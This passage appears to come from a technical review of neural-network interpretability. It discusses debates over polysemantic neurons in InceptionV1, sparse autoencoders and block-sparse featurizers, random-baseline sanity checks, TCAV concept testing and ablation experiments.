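The new description covers more than cats and cars. HeadTopics reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, and notes that round shapes reduce its response. The neuron doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The pool table and the flames are the most informative examples, because someone who thought of 4e:55 as a mixture of cats and cars would not have predicted them.

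In a passage quoted on the blog thezvi, Cammarata reports that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred "pose" neurons, each of which detects a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. Some supposed dog neurons may therefore detect an orientation or outline that cars also have, which would explain why a car detector has positive weights to them.

Cammarata also argues that superposition is useful only if later neurons can read the hidden feature back out, as the next layer did in the example with three features. He says that no later neuron in InceptionV1 reads the combination in the car circuit. He and Olah found the circuit in 2019, and he never saw another like it and knows of no second published example. Many researchers have found polysemantic neurons in other networks, but superposition is only one possible explanation for polysemanticity.

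Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. HeadTopics reports that the new version describes the neuron as still detecting cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. This claim is weaker than saying the neuron simply detects V shapes. If the neuron responds more to a cat's face than to an equally sharp V in a flame, a complete description has to mention cats. The original description also included cats' legs, which are less obviously V-shaped than their faces.

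### Recursive generalization

A shared shape may explain 4e:55, but other neurons respond to things with no visible feature in common. Cammarata explains most of these by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first learns one pattern and then extends to related ones. In his example, a neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

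Training could produce such a chain. "Diy" and "do it yourself" tend to be followed by similar text, so a neuron that already helps with one can help with the other once training changes its incoming weights. Each step is small and sensible, but someone who sees only the two ends will think they are unrelated.

Superposition and recursive generalization explain mixed neurons differently. In superposition, the network can represent two features with one neuron because they rarely occur together, and many other pairings would have worked as well. In recursive generalization, the pairing reflects a similarity that the network uses. A label listing two or three related meanings would then describe the neuron reasonably well, although it would take longer to find.

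The idea had already appeared in a subsection of Goh and colleagues' work on CLIP, but Cammarata had not then watched neurons change during training. He has since retrained InceptionV1 in its original form and followed the least understandable neurons he could find. He reports that the range of things they responded to grew too broad, but that the new things were still related to the old ones.

### Retraining InceptionV1

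The essay's best evidence comes from changing the network's architecture. Few neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 seemed to mean anything, and their visualizations were mostly collages. Cammarata thinks that faults in the architecture kept the late layers from learning well, and that weak tools made them look even worse. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, with later improvements to the architecture, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

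If the original layer had mixed its features because it ran out of neurons, a network of the same size should have had the same problem. A shortage was never very likely in that layer anyway, since it has 1,024 channels for 1,000 classes. The improved layer is therefore limited evidence about the rest of the network, because the middle layers may need to detect many more things than there are classes. Cammarata says the improved network is broadly understandable at every depth, but his figure of 99% to 100% is for the last layer.

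He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller ones should combine more unrelated things, since they have fewer neurons. He found instead that their neurons had broader meanings. A single neuron might cover many kinds of car, while the larger versions had several neurons for particular cars. If other researchers can repeat this result, it will be harder to reconcile with superposition than any new interpretation of 4e:55, because it comes from comparing networks rather than from finding a clever description of one neuron.

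Cammarata also reports preliminary audits of language models. In an audit of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood, although these figures depend on what counts as one job. thezvi points out that the 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata could interpret in a language model in 2023, though commentators have compared the two.

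### Objections to the essay

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic.

This is a serious objection because people are good at finding something in common after the fact. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an otherwise sympathetic response, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy produces. The example is meant to show that a seemingly random mixture can make sense, but it also shows how broad a category can be and still count as one meaning. Italy makes thousands of other products, and "made in Italy" is a good description only if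 the neuron responds to those as well.

Nanda also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture, according to Hindustan Times. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The neuron's label could be correct without revealing what the combination does. Unusual inputs are a related difficulty. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one reason for studying networks is to anticipate problems that nobody has yet observed. A description tested only on ordinary photographs may be of little help with this, as the grey-pixel neuron in an earlier section showed.

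Chris Potts of Stanford University was more dismissive, saying that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. That estimate concerns much larger networks than InceptionV1, so it casts more doubt on the essay's optimism about current AI systems than on its account of 4e:55.

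The essay has not been peer reviewed, and Cammarata labels it a working hypothesis. In *AI's black box may not be so black after all*, van Rooyen (2026) reports that South African experts called its claims unverified. Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it stands to gain if people believe they can understand neural networks. But Cammarata is arguing against an interpretation he helped popularise, which makes it less likely that he just found what he expected.

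Goodfire published the promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) study a language model from the Qwen family, so their measurements can't confirm the claims about InceptionV1. They are also more cautious than the essay's title, and write that "Some neurons are genuinely polysemantic". They accept that the number of meanings a neuron has depends on what counts as a single concept, so they classify it mainly by how earlier neurons activate it and how later ones use it.

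Superposition could also exist in a layer where every neuron makes sense on its own. A neuron can detect V shapes and also combine with others to help represent something that has no separate neuron in that layer. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* describes extra curve features that are represented this way. Researchers would still have to explain such combinations even if they had better labels for the neurons.

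### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The two explanations predict different results when someone retrains or tests the network.

| Experiment | Prediction if similarity explains the mixture | Prediction if superposition explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Train again from different random weights | Cats share neurons with cars and other V-shaped things again | Cats share neurons with different things each time |
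| Train on images where cats and cars often appear together | The shared neuron remains | The network tends to separate them |
| Show drawings of plain V shapes | Strong responses | Weak responses |
| Make the network smaller | Neurons cover broader, related groups | Neurons mix more unrelated things |

The drawings would be the easiest test. Cammarata and colleagues tested the curve detectors this way, using plain curves to rule out that neuron 379 was detecting clocks. For 4e:55, researchers would also need photographs of cats edited to have rounded faces but the same eyes and fur. If the response disappeared, the V shape would be necessary. If much of it remained, the neuron would also be detecting something else about cats, which the revised essay seems to allow.

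Training from different random weights tests superposition more directly, because the hypothesis implies that many pairings are about equally good. But researchers must fix a measure of similarity in advance. Otherwise, they could explain almost any recurring pairing as a similarity they had not noticed.

A control for the human tendency to find patterns would also help. Researchers could mix the images that most strongly activate two unrelated neurons, show people these mixtures alongside sets from single neurons, and ask what the images in each set have in common, without saying which sets are mixed. If people found a convincing answer for the mixtures as often as for neurons like 4e:55, the V shape would be much weaker evidence. In a stricter version, people would use their answer to predict the neuron's response to new photographs.

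The network's mistakes could also provide evidence. If a small network has merged several kinds of car into one neuron, it should confuse those cars with each other. If it relies on superposition, the presence of two features should sometimes make it detect a third that is absent, as with "dog", "heart" and "apple". Researchers could look for this using images that combine objects rarely seen together.

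Finally, researchers could study how a neuron affects later layers. A neuron's outgoing weights are the same every time it fires, so a neuron that mixed two unrelated features would tend to push later layers towards both, and other neurons would have to cancel the wrong one. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied this in language models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, as part of an Anthropic programme independent of Goodfire's work. One neuron adds the name "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel, so seemingly unrelated inputs lead to the same output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Researchers could run a similar test on 4e:55 by changing its activation and measuring the effect on the neurons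 in mixed5a. If those that respond to cats and those that respond to cars both use it as evidence of a pointed outline, there is no wrong meaning to cancel.

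## Splitting a layer's activity into directions and regions

Some neurons respond to several things, and some features are spread over several neurons, so researchers have looked for other ways to divide up a layer. In 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* did this for one photograph at a time, using non-negative matrix factorisation. For mixed4d, the method arranges the activations in a table A, with a row for each of the 196 positions and a column for each of the 528 channels. It then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to A:

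A ≈ PG, with no negative numbers in P or G.

Each row of G is a group of channels in fixed proportions, and the matching column of P maps where that group is active. Six groups need 6 × (196 + 528) = 4,344 numbers instead of 103,488.

Here is a small example with three positions and three channels.

| Position | Floppy ear | Snout | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper part of the head | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Lower part of the head | 1 | 2 | 0 |
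| Grass beside the dog | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The ear and snout channels rise and fall together, so a single group with one part ear and two parts snout reproduces both columns. Its strength is 2 in the first row, 1 in the second and 0 in the third. A second group contains only the ball. Because no number is negative, the groups cannot cancel each other out. This method suits InceptionV1, whose ReLUs never output negative values, but not the running vector of a transformer, which can contain them.

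Olah and colleagues accepted that any grouping loses information, and they chose what the groups should preserve based on the purpose of the explanation. A more serious limitation is that the groups apply to only one photograph. The ear channel might join a different group in another photograph, so nobody can look up what "group 2" means or study how it connects to later layers.

### Sparse autoencoders

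A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns one set of directions for all photographs. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer, without changing the image network itself. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes a list of feature values,

z = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ),

and the decoder uses them to reconstruct the activations:

x̂ = W_d z + b.

Each column of W_d is a direction, meaning a fixed combination of neurons, and the matching entry of z is the amount of that direction in the reconstruction. There are usually many more features than neurons. Training minimises

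‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty that keeps most feature values at zero.

The earlier superposition example had three features in a layer of two numbers, with the directions (0.87, 0.5) for a cat face, (−0.87, 0.5) for a car front and (0, −1) for a trumpet. Suppose an SAE has learned exactly these directions, uses them in both the encoder and the decoder, and has no biases.

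| In the photograph | Activations | Feature values | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.87, 0.5) | 1, 0, 0 | (0.87, 0.5) | 0 |
| Cat and car | (0, 1) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| Cat, car and trumpet | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

In the first row, the SAE turns a mixture of two neurons into one active feature. In the last row, the directions of the three objects have already cancelled in the layer, so the SAE misses all three objects and its reconstruction is still perfect.

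Training needs the sparsity penalty as well as reconstruction to find these directions, because an SAE with four features pointing right, left, up and down could also reconstruct every activation perfectly. That SAE would need two features for a cat, with values of 0.87 and 0.5, so its penalty would be 1.37λ, compared with λ for an SAE that has a cat feature. Sparsity therefore favours the more meaningful directions in this case. But it can also favour the wrong ones. If cats and cars always appeared together, a single feature pointing up would reconstruct the pair with half the penalty of two separate features.

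The penalty also makes correct values too small. For the cat, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, that minimum is at z = 0.9 instead of 1. A common variant, the TopK SAE, has no penalty and keeps only the K largest feature values.

SAEs rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions in a layer's activations. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which there are many more directions than neurons, any two directions are nearly perpendicular, only a few are active at once, and each matches a concept that people understand. The first two conditions are compatible because random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, two of them typically have a cosine of only about 0.04. However, Chiaburu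 and colleagues point out that an SAE can satisfy all the measurable conditions without its directions matching anything a person would recognise.

### Curve features between the neurons

Gorton re-examined the first five layers of InceptionV1 with SAEs in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. Gorton trained them on activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring positions with large activations because most positions show little but background. In mixed3b, the SAE covered only the 96 channels of the 5 × 5 branch, where the curve detectors are concentrated. It had 768 features, eight times the number of channels.

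Gorton then tested the features with drawn curves, as Cammarata and colleagues had tested the neurons. Some features closely matched known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between them.

The SAEs also divided some neurons into simpler parts. Neuron 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. The SAE had one feature for boundaries in general and another for boundaries of fur. Neuron 359 responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the SAE split it mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third that responded to both.

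Gorton suspected that the third feature, the double-curve one, was a failure of the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty. The double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that how a neuron divides into features depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

Gorton called the work a very early report and did not try to show systematically how typical the examples were. Gorton also assumed that features would mostly stay within one branch of a layer, which later proved wrong. When Gorton trained an SAE on all of mixed3b, even the feature most concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there.

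*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) applied TopK SAEs to mixed4a through mixed4e, with 16 times as many features as channels and 32 active at once. In the 5 × 5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c, many features depended on an animal's pose or position in the image. In mixed4d and mixed4e, they seemed specific to particular species. Bozoukov also traced a connection from features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b to a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, and then to features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. This resembles the dog-head circuit found in the neurons, but these are again selected examples.

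### Features in CLIP and DINOv2

Researchers can compare SAE features from CLIP and DINOv2 with photographs that people have already labelled in detail. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) does this with CUB, a collection of bird photographs with labels for details such as the colour and pattern of each body part. For some features, the photographs that activated them most strongly shared all their labelled concepts, but those for feature 3067 did not. These examples are too few to show which kind of feature is more common.

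Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, made a systematic comparison. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the vectors that CLIP and DINOv2 produce for whole images. For every label, they looked for features that were active in the images with that label and inactive in the others, using the score

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

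An SAE may split one concept over several features, so Klotz and colleagues also tried groups of up to three. They chose the feature that fitted best, then looked for another that covered the images the first had missed, and counted the concept as present if any feature in the group was active. Suppose ten photographs show a striped bird. One feature is active in five of them and in no other photographs, so its F1 is 0.67. A second is active in four of the other five and in one photograph without stripes, so its F1 is 0.53. Together they cover nine of the ten with one false positive, which raises the F1 to 0.9.

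This rule works well when the SAE has divided a concept into separate cases. It works less well for Klotz and colleagues' example of a striped belly, because one feature detects stripes, another detects the belly, and both would have to be active.

The groups matched the labels better than single features did, for all four types of SAE and on both CUB and COCO. But every SAE scored well below linear probes trained directly on the labels. The vectors therefore contained information about these concepts that the SAEs had not separated into features.

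A matching feature might still respond to something that merely accompanies the concept, such as a bird's usual background. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in only one attribute, and checked the results by hand. In one pair, a bird's breast changes from plain to spotted, and in another, an umbrella disappears from a street scene. If the matched features encode the attribute, they should switch on when it appears and off when it disappears.

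Larger SAEs often matched labels better without doing better on this test. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, the match improved up to 2,048 features, while the response to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend SAEs of moderate size. A very large SAE may divide a concept so finely that three features no longer cover it, although their experiments do not establish this as the cause.

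### From single directions to regions

If a concept regularly needs several directions, a single direction may be too small a unit. For example, a curve's orientation is continuous and returns to its starting point after a full turn. Suppose a layer represents the orientation θ by two numbers, (cos θ, sin θ), which trace a circle as the curve turns. An SAE that uses one feature at a time has to divide this circle into segments.

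| Number of SAE features | Angle between neighbours | Largest squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0.50 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.15 |
| 12 | 30° | 0.07 |
| 36 | 10° | 0.01 |

No row in the table gives the true number of curve features. A larger SAE will find more of them, each covering a narrower range of orientations, and every one will pass a test with drawn curves. Two directions used together would represent every orientation exactly.

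Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, turned this idea into a method, the block-sparse featurizer. It arranges the directions in small blocks and switches each block on or off as a whole:

x̂ = Σ_g z_g D_g.

Here D_g contains the b directions of block g, and z_g is a vector of b numbers. Two of the three versions keep the k blocks whose vectors have the greatest length, ‖z_g‖, and set the others to zero. The third shortens every vector and removes those that reach zero. The vector's length shows how strongly the concept is present, and its direction shows which variety of the concept it is. In a two-direction block for curves, (2, 0) and (0, 2) would be equally strong responses to curves at different orientations. The numbers can be negative, so the vector can point to any angle on a circle.

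Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They placed shapes, including circles, spheres and rings, each in its own random set of dimensions, and added a few together at a time. Then they measured how much of each shape's variation the best-matching block reproduced. The block-sparse featurizers had an R² of 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.99 was the best achievable. A TopK SAE reached about 0.53.

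The test was favourable to blocks because Fel and colleagues generated the data under the same assumption that their method makes, and scored each shape by one block. In an SAE, a block is a single direction, which can reproduce at most half the variation of a circle. The result shows that the method can recover such regions where they exist, but not that neural networks contain them.

On a real network, reconstruction accuracy can't determine the right block size, because using more numbers always improves it. Fel and colleagues therefore counted the bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy. A description has to specify which directions are active, and blocks do this in fewer bits. Naming 8 blocks of four directions out of 4,096 blocks takes about 81 bits, whereas naming 32 separate directions out of 16,384 takes about 330. For DINOv3, blocks of two to four directions gave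 the shortest descriptions, shorter than an SAE's at every size tested. When Fel and colleagues allowed each block 16 dimensions, the blocks used only about three on average.

In InceptionV1, one block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation, while each neuron or SAE feature covered only a narrow range. As the curve turns, the block's contribution m traces a closed loop, which Fel and colleagues broke down into waves:

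m(θ) = Σ_ω (a_ω cos ωθ + c_ω sin ωθ).

The wave with ω = 1, which distinguishes every orientation, accounts for 59% of the variation. The wave with ω = 2, which repeats every half turn, accounts for 18%, and the wave with ω = 3 for 12%. Fel and colleagues think the ω = 2 wave explains why some families of curve neurons respond alike to curves half a turn apart. If neuron 359 belongs to one of these families, its double-curve feature may reflect the shape of the loop rather than a failure of Gorton's SAE.

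The loop is partly expected, because any set of neurons with overlapping preferences for orientation will produce one as the curve turns. "Ten curve detectors" and "one curve region" can therefore both describe the same activations correctly. But the method kept the loop together in one block even though it had no information about orientation during training. Fel and colleagues describe their analysis of this network as purely statistical, so it does not show that later layers use the region as a unit.

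They also found two blocks in DINOv3 that track lighting. They rendered twelve 3D models, including a cow and a teapot, with the sun in different positions. One block tracked the amount of sunlight on the object, and the other tracked the amount of shadow. The same two blocks responded for all twelve objects, which is more informative than how closely they tracked the lighting, because the researchers picked them for that. An SAE would probably have divided the lighting into many separate features.

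Most of the team works at Goodfire, and it includes Cammarata, who led the original study of the curve detectors. The researchers do not claim that blocks are the right unit everywhere, and they suspect that blocks would suit language and video poorly.

### How well the features can be described

A method can reconstruct a layer accurately and compactly with parts that make no sense to people. To measure how interpretable SAE features are, Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a test from language models. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and a captioning model described the texture, shapes and colours in each square. A language model then received the captions of five images that strongly activated a feature, together with the feature's activation in each square, and described what the feature detects. A language model used this description to predict the activations in ten new images,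 half of them random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The researchers tested 27 combinations of three types of SAE, three image encoders (DINOv2, caption-trained SigLIP and a vision transformer) and three datasets. The third type of SAE, matching pursuit, selects its features one after another. The table also includes the monosemanticity score, which measures the similarity among images that activate a feature. Both scores are averages over many features, and each range covers the nine combinations for one type of SAE.

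| Type of SAE | Features active at once | Reconstruction (R²) | Prediction score | Monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | about 50% | 0.93–0.99 | 0.15–0.35 | 0.003–0.106 |
| TopK | about 20% | 0.90–0.99 | 0.02–0.16 | 0.002–0.058 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.89–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 | 0.0004–0.015 |

Reconstruction was good throughout, but no average prediction score reached 0.5. Matching pursuit had the highest prediction scores but the lowest monosemanticity scores, so the best type depends on which interpretability score is used. Across all 27 combinations, Chiaburu and colleagues found few strong correlations among the usual measures, and some of those were the opposite of what was expected. For example, SAEs with fewer active features tended to have directions that overlapped more, although the linear representation hypothesis calls for few active features and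 little overlap.

These results are weaker evidence against SAEs in general than they may seem. An SAE in which half the features are active is hardly sparse, and Klotz and colleagues' SAEs mostly used only 32 features at a time. The correlations largely reflect differences between three types of SAE. The main comparison also leaves out the encoders' own neurons, so it can't show whether the SAEs did better or worse than those neurons. But the matching pursuit SAEs were very sparse, and their scores were still modest.

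The low scores may partly come from the captions. A caption of one square can lose most of what distinguishes a feature, especially if the feature concerns a shape spanning several squares. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of a low score comes from the feature and how much from the captioner or the language model. Shuffling the captions in one configuration reduced the score from 0.35 to about zero, so they do carry relevant information. A model given the images directly might score higher.

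A small user study of only two features, one for branches and one for water, suggests that the automatic scores are somewhat related to human judgement. Over 14 images, the correlation between the language model's scores and the participants' scores was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be strong or almost absent. The language model predicted both features better than the participants did on average, so captioning did not put it at a disadvantage in this study.

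### Comparison with random directions

A feature can also receive a good description for reasons that have little to do with what the SAE has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all directions were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions, and one of these three found only 3. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9% of the directions.

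In a more realistic version, some directions were much more common than others. TopK then found 43% of the directions and the other three found 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. The two-number example shows how this can happen. An SAE with features pointing right, left, up and down reconstructs everything, but it finds only the trumpet's direction and misses the cat's and the car's.

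Korznikov and colleagues then compared trained SAEs on language models with versions that stayed partly random. One version kept the decoder's directions fixed at random values, and another did the same with the encoder. A third let the decoder's directions move during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

| Measure | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
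|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from a description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe on single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in changing one fact but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third baseline, "Soft-Frozen Decoder", generally came closest to the trained SAEs, but it is less random than its name might suggest. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with an entirely new direction, far more than a random direction would have by chance. With completely random decoder directions, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to around 0.6. The probing result is the most worrying, because accuracy stayed at about 0.70, equal to the trained SAE's at the same sparsity. With 73,728 features to choose from, a few will match almost any label by accident.

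The researchers suspect that trained SAEs often leave their directions close to where they started. Chiaburu and colleagues' data contain a hint of this. They measured the greatest overlap between any two directions in a standard SAE as 0.2111 for both the vision transformer and SigLIP, and 0.3146 for DINOv2, on every dataset. Such exact agreement would be odd if training had moved the directions far from a shared random start.

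Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. In many settings, the features SAEs found in a random model were about as easy to describe as those from a trained one. These features may still reflect real structure in the input, because a random network preserves much of that structure, as the digit network did in Alain and Bengio's experiment with untrained layers.

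Supporters of SAEs can answer some of these criticisms. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising current evaluation methods, not SAEs themselves, and TopK's success on the simpler artificial data shows that recovery is possible. Heap and colleagues mention that Bricken's team, which helped introduce SAEs to language-model research, found a clear difference between trained and random networks with a single layer. Karvonen's team found one in networks trained on chess games. Even where the scores were similar, Heap and colleagues noticed that features of random models tended to respond to one or a few particular words, while those of trained models became less tied to single words in later layers.

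Klotz and colleagues give the most direct answer for vision, comparing trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. The monosemanticity score was almost the same for these baselines, and a measure of how well the SAE preserves similarities between images was higher for the untrained SAE. But the baselines matched human labels clearly less well, and their response to edited images was almost zero. The trained features therefore contained information about birds and objects that the random ones did not. An SAE with random directions and a trained encoder, like one of Korznikov and colleagues' baselines, would be harder to beat than an entirely untrained one.

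## Whether hidden layers explain decisions better than pixel heat maps

An accurately described feature may still play no part in the classification, so researchers have to compare hidden layers with heat maps by how well each helps people find a classifier's faults, predict its response to a new photograph, or change that response. The experiments favour hidden layers on some of these tasks, but most of the clear successes came when somebody already knew, or had guessed, what to look for.

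### Testing a layer for stripes

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which a researcher can use to test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra". The researcher collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, then trains a linear probe on one layer's activations to tell the two sets apart. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the probe's boundary and points towards "striped".

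The next step goes beyond a probe. For each zebra photograph x, the researcher calculates how fast the zebra score would rise if the layer's activations moved slightly in that direction:

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

Here f(x) is the layer's activations, and h is the rest of the network, from that layer to the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. A saliency map uses the same kind of derivative as S(x), but for the brightness of one pixel in one photograph. TCAV gives one number for a whole class, and that number concerns a property that people can name.

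Any two sets of photographs will produce some direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In InceptionV1, this check removed "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras in mixed4a, and left "striped" as the most important concept. "Red" was important for fire engines and "arms" for dumbbells, although neither concept appears in a class label. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", a bias that someone deploying the network might want to know about.

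The check doesn't rule out a high score caused by something that often appears alongside the concept. Suppose the striped photographs also contain more grass than the random ones, and the layer has one neuron for stripes and one for grass. The direction might then be (0.8, 0.6). If the zebra score depends only on grass, with a weight of 1, then S = 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 for every zebra photograph. The TCAV score is then 1, the highest possible, even though stripes have no effect on the zebra score, and new random photographs would give much the same result. The TCAV score also counts a tiny positive derivative as much as a large one.

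To compare TCAV with saliency maps, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom. The word always matched the photograph in one dataset and was less reliable in the others. They then tested the networks on photographs without words to find out whether each relied on the picture or the word, so that they could check the explanations against the result. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores agreed. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the words became less reliable, and the TCAV scores for the picture rose too.

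Fifty people then looked at saliency maps from two of the networks and rated the importance of the picture and the word. They correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because TCAV received the two candidate concepts in advance and no participant had to interpret its scores. Even so, the maps failed to show people which concept the networks relied on more.

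Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The network often graded mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that a type of aneurysm typical of moderate disease had a fairly strong influence on the "mild" grade, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less importance. A heat map could have marked the aneurysms in one photograph, but the doctor would have had to notice the pattern across many patients herself.

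### Removing neurons and changing features

TCAV estimates the effect of a very small change. A more direct test is to make a large change and run the rest of the network. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, describes the ability to establish causes as an important advantage of such tests.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) removed single neurons and measured the fall in accuracy separately for each class, since a neuron may be vital to a few classes but barely affect the average. Bau and colleagues did the same in the ski-resort experiment described earlier. They also tested the network with only the 20 units most important for ski resorts left in the layer. It still recognised ski resorts fairly well, but its accuracy over all 365 classes fell from 53.3% to 2.1%, which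 shows how specialised the units are.

If removing a neuron has a small effect, the result is harder to interpret than if the effect is large, because another neuron may perform the same function. Räuker and colleagues note that the effect can depend on which other neurons are also removed, and mention averaging over many combinations of removed neurons as a remedy.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, make the same kind of change to SAE features. They encode a patch's activations x into feature values, reconstruct x from them, and record the reconstruction error. Then they change one feature value, reconstruct again, and add the recorded error back. Without that last step, the SAE's own mistakes would enter the network together with the intended change. The algebra simplifies to

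x′ = x + (z′ₖ − zₖ)wₖ,

where zₖ is the old value of feature k, z′ₖ is the new one and wₖ is the feature's direction. Everything the SAE failed to capture stays in place. The researchers then compare the output for x with the output for x′.

Stevens and colleagues report that changing features for bird markings altered the predicted species in the expected way. In a network that labels every part of a scene, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" and leave the other labels intact. A heat map doesn't allow a comparable experiment, because the highlighted area may contain several things and there is no way to remove just one of them. Stevens and colleagues make the same complaint about TCAV, which they describe as revealing only correlations. That seems too harsh, since TCAV's derivative measures an effect on the class score. Its weakness is instead that the direction may include more than the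 concept.

SAE features can have this weakness too. In the earlier example of three overlapping directions, a photograph with a cat and a car gave readouts of 0.5 for both cat and car. Setting the cat feature to zero subtracts 0.5 times the cat direction. The cat readout falls to 0 as intended, but the car readout rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because the cat direction had been partly cancelling it. If the label then changes to "car", the stronger car signal is partly responsible.

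*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) tests both approaches on a network that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. For eight SAE features, such as landing gear and fuselage windows, Sharma blurred the part of the photograph where the feature was most active and, in a separate test, suppressed the feature itself. The controls were blurring a random part and suppressing a random feature. Some features responded to more than one thing, and the evidence for a class was often spread over several features and regions. Sharma chose the eight features because they looked interpretable, so a typical feature may be harder to interpret.

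### Predicting a feature's response

Two features may be active on exactly the same patches but encode different properties, such as whether a bird has spots and how dense the spots are, so marking the active region can't distinguish them. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) turn one feature up or down, then use a second network to convert the altered patch vectors back into an image. From the photographs, one feature seemed to encode something about pale tail feathers, or perhaps the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Turning it up made the tail brighter and whiter, which favoured the pale-feather explanation.

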